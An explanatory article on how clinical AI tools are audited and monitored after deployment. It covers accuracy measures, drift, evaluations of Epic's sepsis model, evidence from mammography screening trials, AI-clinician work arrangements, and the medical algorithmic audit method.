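# Audits and feedback loops for clinical AI tools, and the division of work between the tools and clinicians

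## Clinical AI tools and why they need checking after introduction

A clinical AI tool is software that uses machine learning to inform or carry out part of a patient's care. Hospitals use such tools to read scans, estimate which patients are about to deteriorate, write up consultations and suggest diagnoses. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had listed 1,016 AI-enabled devices by March 2025. It also cites an analysis of 100 commercial radiology products that found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of them.

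Even a well-tested clinical AI tool has been tested only on particular patients and equipment, during a particular period. The hospital that buys it has different patients and equipment, both of which will keep changing, and the manufacturer may change the software too. A good result at the time of purchase is therefore weak evidence of how the tool will perform two years later, so someone has to check it again.

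Image readers analyse scans and X-rays. For example, some software flags a chest X-ray when it detects signs of pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Risk predictors calculate a score from the patient's record. The Epic Sepsis Model, on the US market since 2018, recalculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. Note-drafting systems include the "ambient scribe", which records a consultation and drafts a note for the clinician to correct and sign. Language-model advisers answer questions in free text. For example, a doctor might describe a case to a general model such as GPT-4 and ask which diagnoses to consider.

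Image readers and risk predictors are easier to check than the other two, because later findings usually show whether the output was right, for example whether the patient had a pneumothorax. A draft note can omit something, invent something or put the emphasis in the wrong place, and no single test result will reveal these errors. Guidance is also uneven. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) advises UK radiology and oncology departments on tools that work on images, but excludes language-model tools and productivity software.

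### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who really have the condition, and it is the figure that a clinician answering alerts experiences directly. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives, and TN and FN for the corresponding negatives:

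- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)
- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP)

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 are ill, it flags 90 ill patients and 90 healthy ones, so half of its alerts are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 are ill, the same tool flags 9 ill patients and 99 healthy ones, so about one alert in twelve is correct.

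Tools that produce a score need two more measures. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches actual risk. If a well-calibrated tool gives a group of patients a risk of 80%, about 80 in 100 have the condition. A tool can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which the ranking of patients stayed stable over nine years but calibration deteriorated, making the stated risks misleading.

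### Evaluation, audit and monitoring

The Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) separates three activities that hospitals often run together. Evaluation is the assessment of a tool before or at the point of introduction, to confirm that it performs as expected. Audit is a structured, periodic review of its outputs against a reference standard, meaning the best available determination of what was true of the patient, such as a pathology result or an expert's adjudication. Monitoring is the continuous or routine observation of indicators that may show a change. (The RCR also uses "post-deployment monitoring" for the whole of a department's checking, audits included, so the word needs some care.)

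In practice, audits take more work than monitoring. To audit a tool that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), somebody has to go back to the images and establish which patients had one. Monitoring can use proxies that are easier to collect, such as the share of X-rays flagged each week or the disagreement rate, which is the share of cases in which the tool and the clinician reach different conclusions. But these proxies are ambiguous. A rise in flagged X-rays may mean that the tool has got worse or that more patients have collapsed lungs, and finding out which requires an audit.

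### How performance changes

Drift is a change over time in patients, data or practice that can alter a tool's performance even when the software stays the same. Guan and colleagues classify drift by what has changed. Here, X is the information the tool receives and Y is the truth about the patient.

- In covariate shift the mix of patients, P(X), changes while the meaning of the findings, P(Y|X), does not. A model developed on elderly patients meets a younger population.
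- In label shift the condition becomes more or less common, so P(Y) changes, while ill and healthy patients look as they did before. An outbreak is the standard example. Sensitivity and specificity hold steady under pure label shift, but positive predictive value and calibration do not.
- In concept shift P(Y|X) itself changes, for instance because new clinical guidelines attach a different diagnosis to the same findings.

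Equipment also affects a tool's results. The RCR reports that a routine upgrade to one site's mammography software tripled the rate at which an unchanged AI tool flagged women for recall. Risk predictors also depend on how a hospital records information. The second version of Epic's sepsis model uses diagnoses, laboratory values, nursing assessments and medication records. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) had to map each input to its equivalent in their own hospitals' records. If a hospital later changes a diagnosis code or a nursing form, the input changes even though the patients have not. Clinical habits affect inputs too. A score that uses antibiotic orders, as the first version of Epic's model did, will shift when doctors start to prescribe earlier.

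How quickly models drift varies. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland in which models predicting death in hospital remained useful for more than a year and then needed retraining. Dutta and colleagues looked week by week for drift in the sepsis model and found none, but they monitored it for less than six months.

A manufacturer's update can change a tool's performance overnight. The RCR describes a department that ran the old and new versions of a lung-nodule tool on the same chest scans. The two versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured size differed enough to alter the follow-up. A patient's care could therefore depend on whether the scan was read before or after the update, though the comparison does not show which version was right. There is less evidence for language models. Guan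 and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 answered a radiology training examination twice, several months apart, and gave a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that variation is probably random, since these models can answer the same question differently on the same day.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

At the time of the Michigan study described below, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used electronic health records from Epic Systems. Epic built the first version of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals started using the model before anyone had published an independent test of it.

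That test came in June 2021, when Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a retrospective study of 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis by combining federal surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes, counting the codes only when there were also signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. By that definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%.

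The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18% of the total), of which 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. It missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. Counting all 843 overstates the model's usefulness, because clinicians had already given most of those patients timely antibiotics. Only 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, had both an alert and late treatment.

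In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who led the study, gave two reasons why Epic's model performed so much worse than claimed. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply differently, and had dated its onset to the moment when a clinician intervened. The model had thus learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that researchers in a later analysis also thought some of the model's inputs might encode what clinicians already suspect. According to Dutta and colleagues' summary of that analysis, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment began.

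Epic disputed the 2021 result. According to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, it objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had ignored other studies. Epic also called Michigan's alert threshold too low. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, and the choice of threshold cannot explain the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Epic's objection about definitions is stronger. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, and when Dutta and colleagues later tested the second version of the model on the same encounters using three accepted definitions of sepsis, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

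A study by MetroHealth and Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, however, supported the use of Epic's warnings, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Another hospital reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after introducing alerts, although Dutta and colleagues consider that before-and-after comparison highly prone to bias. The Michigan study did not test whether patients fared better, and a mediocre predictor may still help if it prompts staff to act sooner.

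Epic released a second version in 2022. The company had begun work on it in February 2021, before the Michigan paper appeared, according to its statement in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Epic replaced a regression formula with a large set of decision trees and adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. It also began to recommend that hospitals train the model on their own data before use. The new version also relies less on antibiotic orders, according to documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

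Later studies evaluated both versions. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined the first version in Houston, where the hospitals had installed it in December 2022, after its successor came out. The median warning time was zero minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same patients at four health systems. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained second version in shadow mode, on live cases without showing the output to clinicians. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), reports a shadow-mode test of the version that Epic supplies without local training.

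| Evaluation | Version and cases | AUC | Positive predictive value (at sensitivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | First; 38,455 hospitalisations | 0.63 | 12% (33%) |
| Ostermayer and colleagues | First; 145,885 emergency encounters | Not given | 7.6% (14.7%), within six hours of the alert |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | First; 227,091 encounters | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% (60%) |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Second; the same encounters | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% (60%) |
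| Dutta and colleagues | Second, locally trained; 198,494 encounters | 0.89 (Sepsis-3) | 11.4% (82%) |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, not locally trained; 31,951 hospitalisations | 0.86 | 14.5% (62%) |

The second version ranks patients better than the first at every site that compared the two. Most of its alerts are still false, partly because sepsis is uncommon among the patients it scores. No single alert threshold suits every hospital. To catch 60% of cases, the four health systems needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 on the same 100-point scale. Wong and colleagues report that, as of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

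### Who can see the errors

Three parties deal with a tool once it is in use, and none of them sees all of its errors. The manufacturer is the company or team that makes the tool and is responsible for it as a product. It knows how the software works and can collect complaints from every customer, so it can notice a fault that occurs once a year at each of fifty hospitals. But it does not treat the patients, and it usually learns what happened to them only if hospitals share their records. The RCR notes that privacy and access restrictions can keep even basic data, such as ethnicity, from suppliers.

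The hospital that deploys a tool holds the pathology reports, later scans and records of deaths, so it is the only party that can routinely compare the tool's output with what turned out to be true. But it has to actually make the comparison, and Wong and colleagues observe that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without doing any validation of their own. The hospital also sees only one population, so it may struggle to tell a local problem from a general one, and if the model is proprietary, it may not be able to find the cause.

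Clinicians can often recognise a false alert when they see the patient, but a missed case produces no alert for them to check. To the staff at Michigan, the 1,709 missed cases looked like any other patient without an alert. Evaluators usually count only the highest score from each hospital stay, which can understate how many false alerts clinicians get. Using this method, Tuttle and colleagues found about 6 false alerts for every true one. When they counted each prediction separately, which is closer to what a doctor on the ward would face, the ratio was about 24 to 1 and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

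A feedback loop is a planned way of getting information about such errors to someone who can change the tool or how it is used. A performative effect is a change in outcomes or records caused by the tool's own output. For example, a sepsis alert can prompt an antibiotic order that later counts as evidence of sepsis.

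## Ways to divide the work between AI and clinicians

A clinical AI tool can advise a doctor who examines every patient, which people call "support", or act on its own while a doctor checks a few cases at the end of the month, which people call "replacement". Most arrangements involve some of each. A tool supports a clinician on a case if the clinician still examines the case and makes the decision. It replaces a clinician to the extent that people no longer do work they used to do on such cases. Seven arrangements cover most current uses.

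| Arrangement | Who looks at the case | Who decides | Human work it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader | A radiologist and the tool, separately | Radiologists | One of two readings |
| Triage | The tool, then one or two radiologists | Radiologists | The second reading of lower-risk scans |
| Ruling out normal cases | The tool, and a clinician only if the tool does not clear the case | The tool, for the cases it clears | All reading of those cases |
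| Deferral by confidence | The tool, and a clinician where a rule requires it | The tool or the clinician, depending on the rule | Depends on the rule |
| Draft with sign-off | The tool, then a clinician | The clinician | Writing, and sometimes interviewing the patient |
| Background check | A clinician, with the tool checking the record | The clinician | None |
| Autonomous action with sampled review | The tool, with a clinician seeing difficult cases and a sample of the rest | The tool | Most individual decisions |

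The evidence is much better for some of these arrangements than for others. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials.

### AI as second reader

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. In Germany, if either radiologist sees something suspicious, both meet a senior colleague at a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). An AI tool can take over one of the two readings or add a third.

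ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, compared ways to divide the reading of mammograms by having two radiologists and an AI tool read the same women's scans. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that one radiologist plus the tool found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from no difference to 9% more. The tool alone found 2% fewer cancers (interval from 7% fewer to 4% more). Both results were "non-inferior", meaning that they ruled out a loss bigger than a margin set in advance. Fredrik Strand, the trial's senior author, told AuntMinnie that AI could now "assist and replace" radiologists' readings in screening.

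But after the readings, radiologists still helped decide which women to recall. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a scan that scored above a set level went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had picked it out. "AI alone" therefore means only that the tool did all the reading.

To audit an AI tool used as a second reader, a hospital needs each reader's result from before the consensus conference. Auditors can then count the cancers that only the tool flagged and those that only the radiologist flagged. They should also follow up the scans that the tool flagged and the conference dismissed, because if the conference routinely dismisses the tool's findings, the hospital has in effect gone back to a single reader.

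In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, an AI tool can add a second check without replacing a radiologist. Radiologists in the AI-STREAM study there found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI assistance and 5.01 without it, with no significant difference in recall rates.

### AI as triage

In triage, the tool determines how much attention clinicians give each case. The main evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish national screening programme. The tool gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The radiologists could see the score, and on higher-risk scans the tool also marked suspicious areas. About 90% of scans went to only one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

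*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the effect on cancer detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) added the cancers that screening had missed. These interval cancers are found after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

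| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure. It does not show that AI-supported screening was better, although Lund University's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases".

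AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than standard reading, but it had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Later screening would have found some of them, so finding those early is useful. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case her treatment was unnecessary. Twenty-three of the 76 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, but about half of those were high-grade.

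The trial also cannot separate the effect of triage from that of the marks on the scans, because the same scans had both. Experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* noted that the trial covered one country, one tool and one type of mammography machine, and that its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

In this arrangement the tool replaces the second radiologist on most scans and supports the first. An audit has to count interval cancers separately for scans with one reader and scans with two, because a triage error is a cancer in a scan that should have had a second reader. Those cancers can take two years to appear, but a hospital can get an earlier estimate by having a second radiologist read a random sample of the low-scoring scans. It should also track the share of scans that score 10, because a change in that share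 changes the workload and the protection women get.

### Ruling out normal cases

Under MASAI's triage, at least one radiologist read every scan. A hospital could go further and let the tool clear the least suspicious scans without anyone reading them. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes an early test of this idea. In 2020, Dembrower and colleagues applied a tool to old scans from 547 women with breast cancer and 6,817 healthy women. They concluded that the tool could roughly halve radiologists' workload, and that it could clear many women's scans without missing any cancer that radiologists would have found.

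PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was a much larger but still indirect test. It covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The tool tagged 56.7% of scans as normal, but radiologists read those too. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, and recall rates were similar.

Those detection rates depend on a large statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, they were 6.4 and 6.0. Radiologists could choose for each scan whether to use the software that displayed the AI results. Some used it for the scans tagged normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, which left the comparison group with more of the suspicious scans. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. Several checks supported the correction, but PRAIM is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Some of the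 researchers also worked for Vara, the tool's manufacturer.

The researchers then recalculated the results as if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard reading, and recalls would have been 15% lower. But screening would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found among the 154,891 normal-tagged scans in the AI group.

The scans tagged normal in the AI group may have contained more cancers than the 20 that radiologists found. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the tool had tagged normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, against 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group. At the comparison group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomly assigned, but radiologists who saw the tag may have looked less carefully. They spent a median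 of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on scans with no tag.

Here the tool fully replaces the radiologist on the scans it clears, so no one can notice an error at the time. Auditors have to link the cleared scans to later cancer diagnoses. They can also ask radiologists to read a sample without seeing the tag, but the sample has to be large, because at one or two detectable cancers per 10,000 cleared scans, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain none.

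### Deferral by confidence

Using the tool to rule out normal cases assumes it is good enough at one end of the scale. A deferral rule applies the same reasoning to the whole scale, giving each case to the tool or the clinician, whichever is more likely to be right.

CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues published in 2023, is the best-known example. It learns from past cases for which it has the tool's score, the clinician's conclusion and the truth about the patient. In simplified form, for each score *s* it estimates:

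- A(s), the probability that the tool is right on cases with that score
- C(s), the probability that the clinician is right on the same cases

If A(s) is greater than C(s), the tool's result stands. Otherwise the case goes to the clinician. The rule can also give more weight to missed disease than to false alarms. In a retrospective test on UK mammograms, which did not affect any patient's care, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, missed no more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%.

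PRAIM used a milder version in live screening, in which the tool replaced no radiologists because they still made every decision. The tool displayed a result only when it was confident, either as a normal tag or as a "safety net" alert. Radiologists read the scan first, and the alert appeared only if they had called a scan normal that the tool rated highly suspicious. They saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds on 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and the study did not follow the women for long enough to tell how often the radiologists were right.

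A true deferral rule is harder to audit than a tool on its own because the rule also depends on the clinicians' accuracy. If trainees replace experienced radiologists, the rule can become wrong even though the software has not changed. Once clinicians stop reading the cases that go to the tool, the hospital can no longer tell how well they would have done on them, so it has to keep sending some of those cases to both the tool and clinicians.

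### Drafts for a clinician to sign

With ambient scribes, the clinician who signs the note makes the final check, and some companies now apply the same arrangement to treatment plans. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes software from Expect Fitness that assigns diagnosis codes based on a questionnaire about pelvic floor problems and drafts an exercise programme. Licensed physical therapists review the plans in the first phase.

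*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), a Google study, tested a more ambitious division of work. A language model, g-AMIE, interviewed patients by text without giving them individual medical advice, then drafted a summary, a diagnosis and a management plan for a primary care physician to review. In 60 simulated consultations, the researchers compared it with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and physicians who worked under the same restrictions. The model took better histories and proposed better plans, and the final decisions after a physician's review were also better. The comparison probably understates what clinicians can do, because they can normally give advice when they see patients.

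g-AMIE interviews the patient instead of the physician, who still makes the decision when signing off its draft. If the model doesn't ask about chest pain, the summary may still look complete, and the physician may have no reason to ask about it. Auditors therefore need to compare the draft with the recording or transcript of the consultation, as well as with the signed version. The share of drafts that clinicians edit is easy to collect, but a low share could mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them closely.

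### Background checks on the clinician's decision

A tool can also check the clinician's work and give advice only if something looks wrong. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model tool called AI Consult in this way. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. AI Consult runs in the background as they fill in the patient's record. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow mark means advice is available, and the clinician must read and acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

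Penda arrived at this design after an earlier version gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in about 60% of visits. Timing also mattered, because when the advice came only once the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to change it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits by clinicians who had the tool with visits by clinicians who did not, 39,849 in total. Independent physicians who reviewed the visit notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in that group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Because the reviewers judged care from written notes,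 some of the reduction in errors may have come from better notes rather than better care. Several authors worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powered the tool.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes in a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without an almost identical tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, which favours the tool, but the confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no effect. Reviewers again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher with the tool.

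The trial does not rule out a small benefit. Treatment failure was rarer than the researchers expected, and they estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation would require more than 100,000 patients. Penda already ran regular clinical audits and gave its clinicians feedback, so the tool had less room to help than it might have elsewhere.

An expert panel then reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of the decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Much of the tool's potential benefit was therefore lost after it had given good advice.

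When an AI tool checks clinicians' work in the background, auditors have to check whether it changes anything. Penda's quality team did this for the earlier version by reviewing 100 random cases, comparing the record before the advice, the advice itself and the record afterwards. Auditors should include visits with no alert, because the tool also makes an error when it marks a wrong decision green. They should also interpret falling alert rates with care. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits that began with a red output fell from 45% to 35%, which they took as a sign that clinicians were learning. But clinicians may also have learned to word records in ways that avoided alerts.

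### Autonomous action with sampled review

In January 2026 Utah agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived those requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

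The tool asks about side effects, checks for allergies and drug interactions, and can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the tool may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician.

Physician review decreases in three phases. In October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began a similarly designed pilot, in which AI writes first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. The terms for Doctronic below come from Healthesystems, a US pharmacy benefits manager, and those for Nolla come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

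| Phase | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients: a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | First 100 patients: a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients: physicians review every decision afterwards | Next 400 patients: a physician reviews prescriptions weekly, afterwards |
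| Three | Physicians review 5–10% each month | A physician reviews at least 10% each month |

Published accounts of Doctronic's terms conflict. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cited a report that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would mean far more prior review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample. The state's letter matches Healthesystems' account of the order of the phases but gives no numbers, and it says Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two.

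The pilot was still in phase one after seven months. Physicians were approving every renewal, so at that stage the arrangement was a draft with sign-off. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying that a physician was reviewing every decision. That reason will no longer apply once phase two begins.

In the first five months the tool recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This second review could only raise the agreement rate. Physicians considered 31% of the tool's refusals overly cautious, and the company said it could tune the system to approve more. The state has started an independent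 review.

Even perfect results in the early phases would not rule out rare harms. When reviewers find no serious errors in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That is 1.2% for 250 patients and 0.24% for 1,250. Sampling in phase three is even less likely to detect rare harms. If the tool makes 1,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 is dangerous, a 10% sample has about a one in ten chance of including a dangerous renewal in a given month.

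In phase three, the tool replaces the prescriber for every case it does not refer to a clinician. An audit should measure harm among patients whose renewals nobody reviewed, using sources such as hospital admissions and pharmacists' reports. It should also test whether the tool refers the right cases, and it needs reviewers who do not work for the company. Nolla's pilot partly meets this last requirement, because a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee its reviews.

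### Does a clinician improve on AI alone?

Most of these arrangements keep a clinician involved in the decision on the assumption that people and tools make different mistakes. PRAIM gives some support for this. The safety net led radiologists to 204 cancers in scans that they had first called normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers in scans that the tool had tagged normal. Clinicians can also examine a patient and ask questions, whereas Penda's tool could use only what the clinician had typed. Some people, including John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, object on principle to AI practising medicine on its own. Whyte also doubts that it can meet the standards expected of humans.

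The best-known evidence on the other side is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which covered 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is probably because someone who is worse than the tool at a task is also bad at telling when the tool is wrong.

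A 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues found the same pattern in diagnosis. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for those with conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group. The Penda alerts suggest something similar happens with real patients, since clinicians often did not act on advice that experts thought was good.

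None of this shows that patients would do better with AI alone. Goh and colleagues used written cases in which someone had already gathered and selected the facts. The Kenyan trial had no AI-only group, and an autonomous version of the tool would have acted on its unsafe advice as well as its good advice. Few of the experiments in the meta-analysis divided the work in advance, as MASAI did. Most gave a person the AI's answer and let them decide how to use it, which may be a poor way to combine the two.

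The case for replacing some human work is strong in mammogram reading. MASAI removed nearly half of the readings without a significant rise in recalls, and in ScreenTrustCAD the tool alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists. The researchers differ in emphasis. Strand speaks of replacing readings, while Jessie Gommers, MASAI's lead author, says in comments reported by AJMC that the results could justify using AI to ease the pressure on radiologists. Letting a tool clear scans with no human reading needs its own prospective trial, because the PRAIM estimate comes from a recalculation.

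For open-ended work such as diagnosis in primary care, there is no comparable evidence for removing the clinician, and the evidence that clinicians use the tool's advice well is also weak. A hospital can test this with its own staff by asking them to record a conclusion before they see the tool's output, as PRAIM's radiologists did before a safety-net alert. It can then compare the clinician's initial conclusion, the tool's output and the final decision with what turned out to be true.

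## What an audit examines and how it is done

To compare a tool's output with what turned out to be true, someone has to decide which cases to check, what counts as an error and how to find errors that nobody noticed at the time. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a five-step method for doing this. It adapts a framework that Raji and colleagues wrote for AI in general. Both use failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering technique in which a team lists the ways a process could fail before it does. The paper's main example is an audit of a tool that detects hip fractures on X-rays.

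Liu and colleagues also count a correct output as an error if the tool reached it for a bad reason, such as diagnosing skin cancer from the surgeon's ink marks around a mole, because the same reasoning will probably fail on another patient. They call a recurring pattern of errors a failure mode. Much of an audit is a search for failure modes, since a hospital can plan for a fault once it knows when to expect it.

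### The medical algorithmic audit

In the first step, scoping, the auditors write down the tool's intended use, which the manufacturer defines, and its intended impact, which the hospital is better placed to define. The hip fracture tool's intended use was to detect fractures at the top of the thigh bone, so that patients could go straight to the orthopaedic team. Its intended impacts included faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. The auditors also name any outcomes that should never happen, as surgeons do with operations on the wrong limb.

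The Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) gives a hypothetical case that shows why intended use matters. A hospital uses a tool to move abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. A child's scan shows bleeding inside the skull, but the tool is not approved for children and does not move the scan up. The radiographer notices the bleed but doesn't mention it, assuming the tool will flag it. The report arrives hours late. An audit would reveal this risk if it compared the patients the tool is approved for with the patients actually being scanned, but not if it only tested the tool on adult scans.

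In the second step, mapping, the auditors trace where the tool's data come from, who sees the result and which existing checks might catch an error. They list possible failures and give each a risk priority number, which combines scores for the failure's severity, its likely frequency and how easily staff could detect it before it did harm. In the hip fracture audit, severity ran from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The auditors left out the detection score because staff could not easily detect most of the failures.

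Liu and colleagues warn that the number ranks risks but does not measure safety. The ranking can also mislead. If auditors multiply the severity and frequency scores, as engineers usually do, a rare failure that could kill someone (4 × 1 = 4) ranks below a fairly minor one that happens several times a day (2 × 4 = 8).

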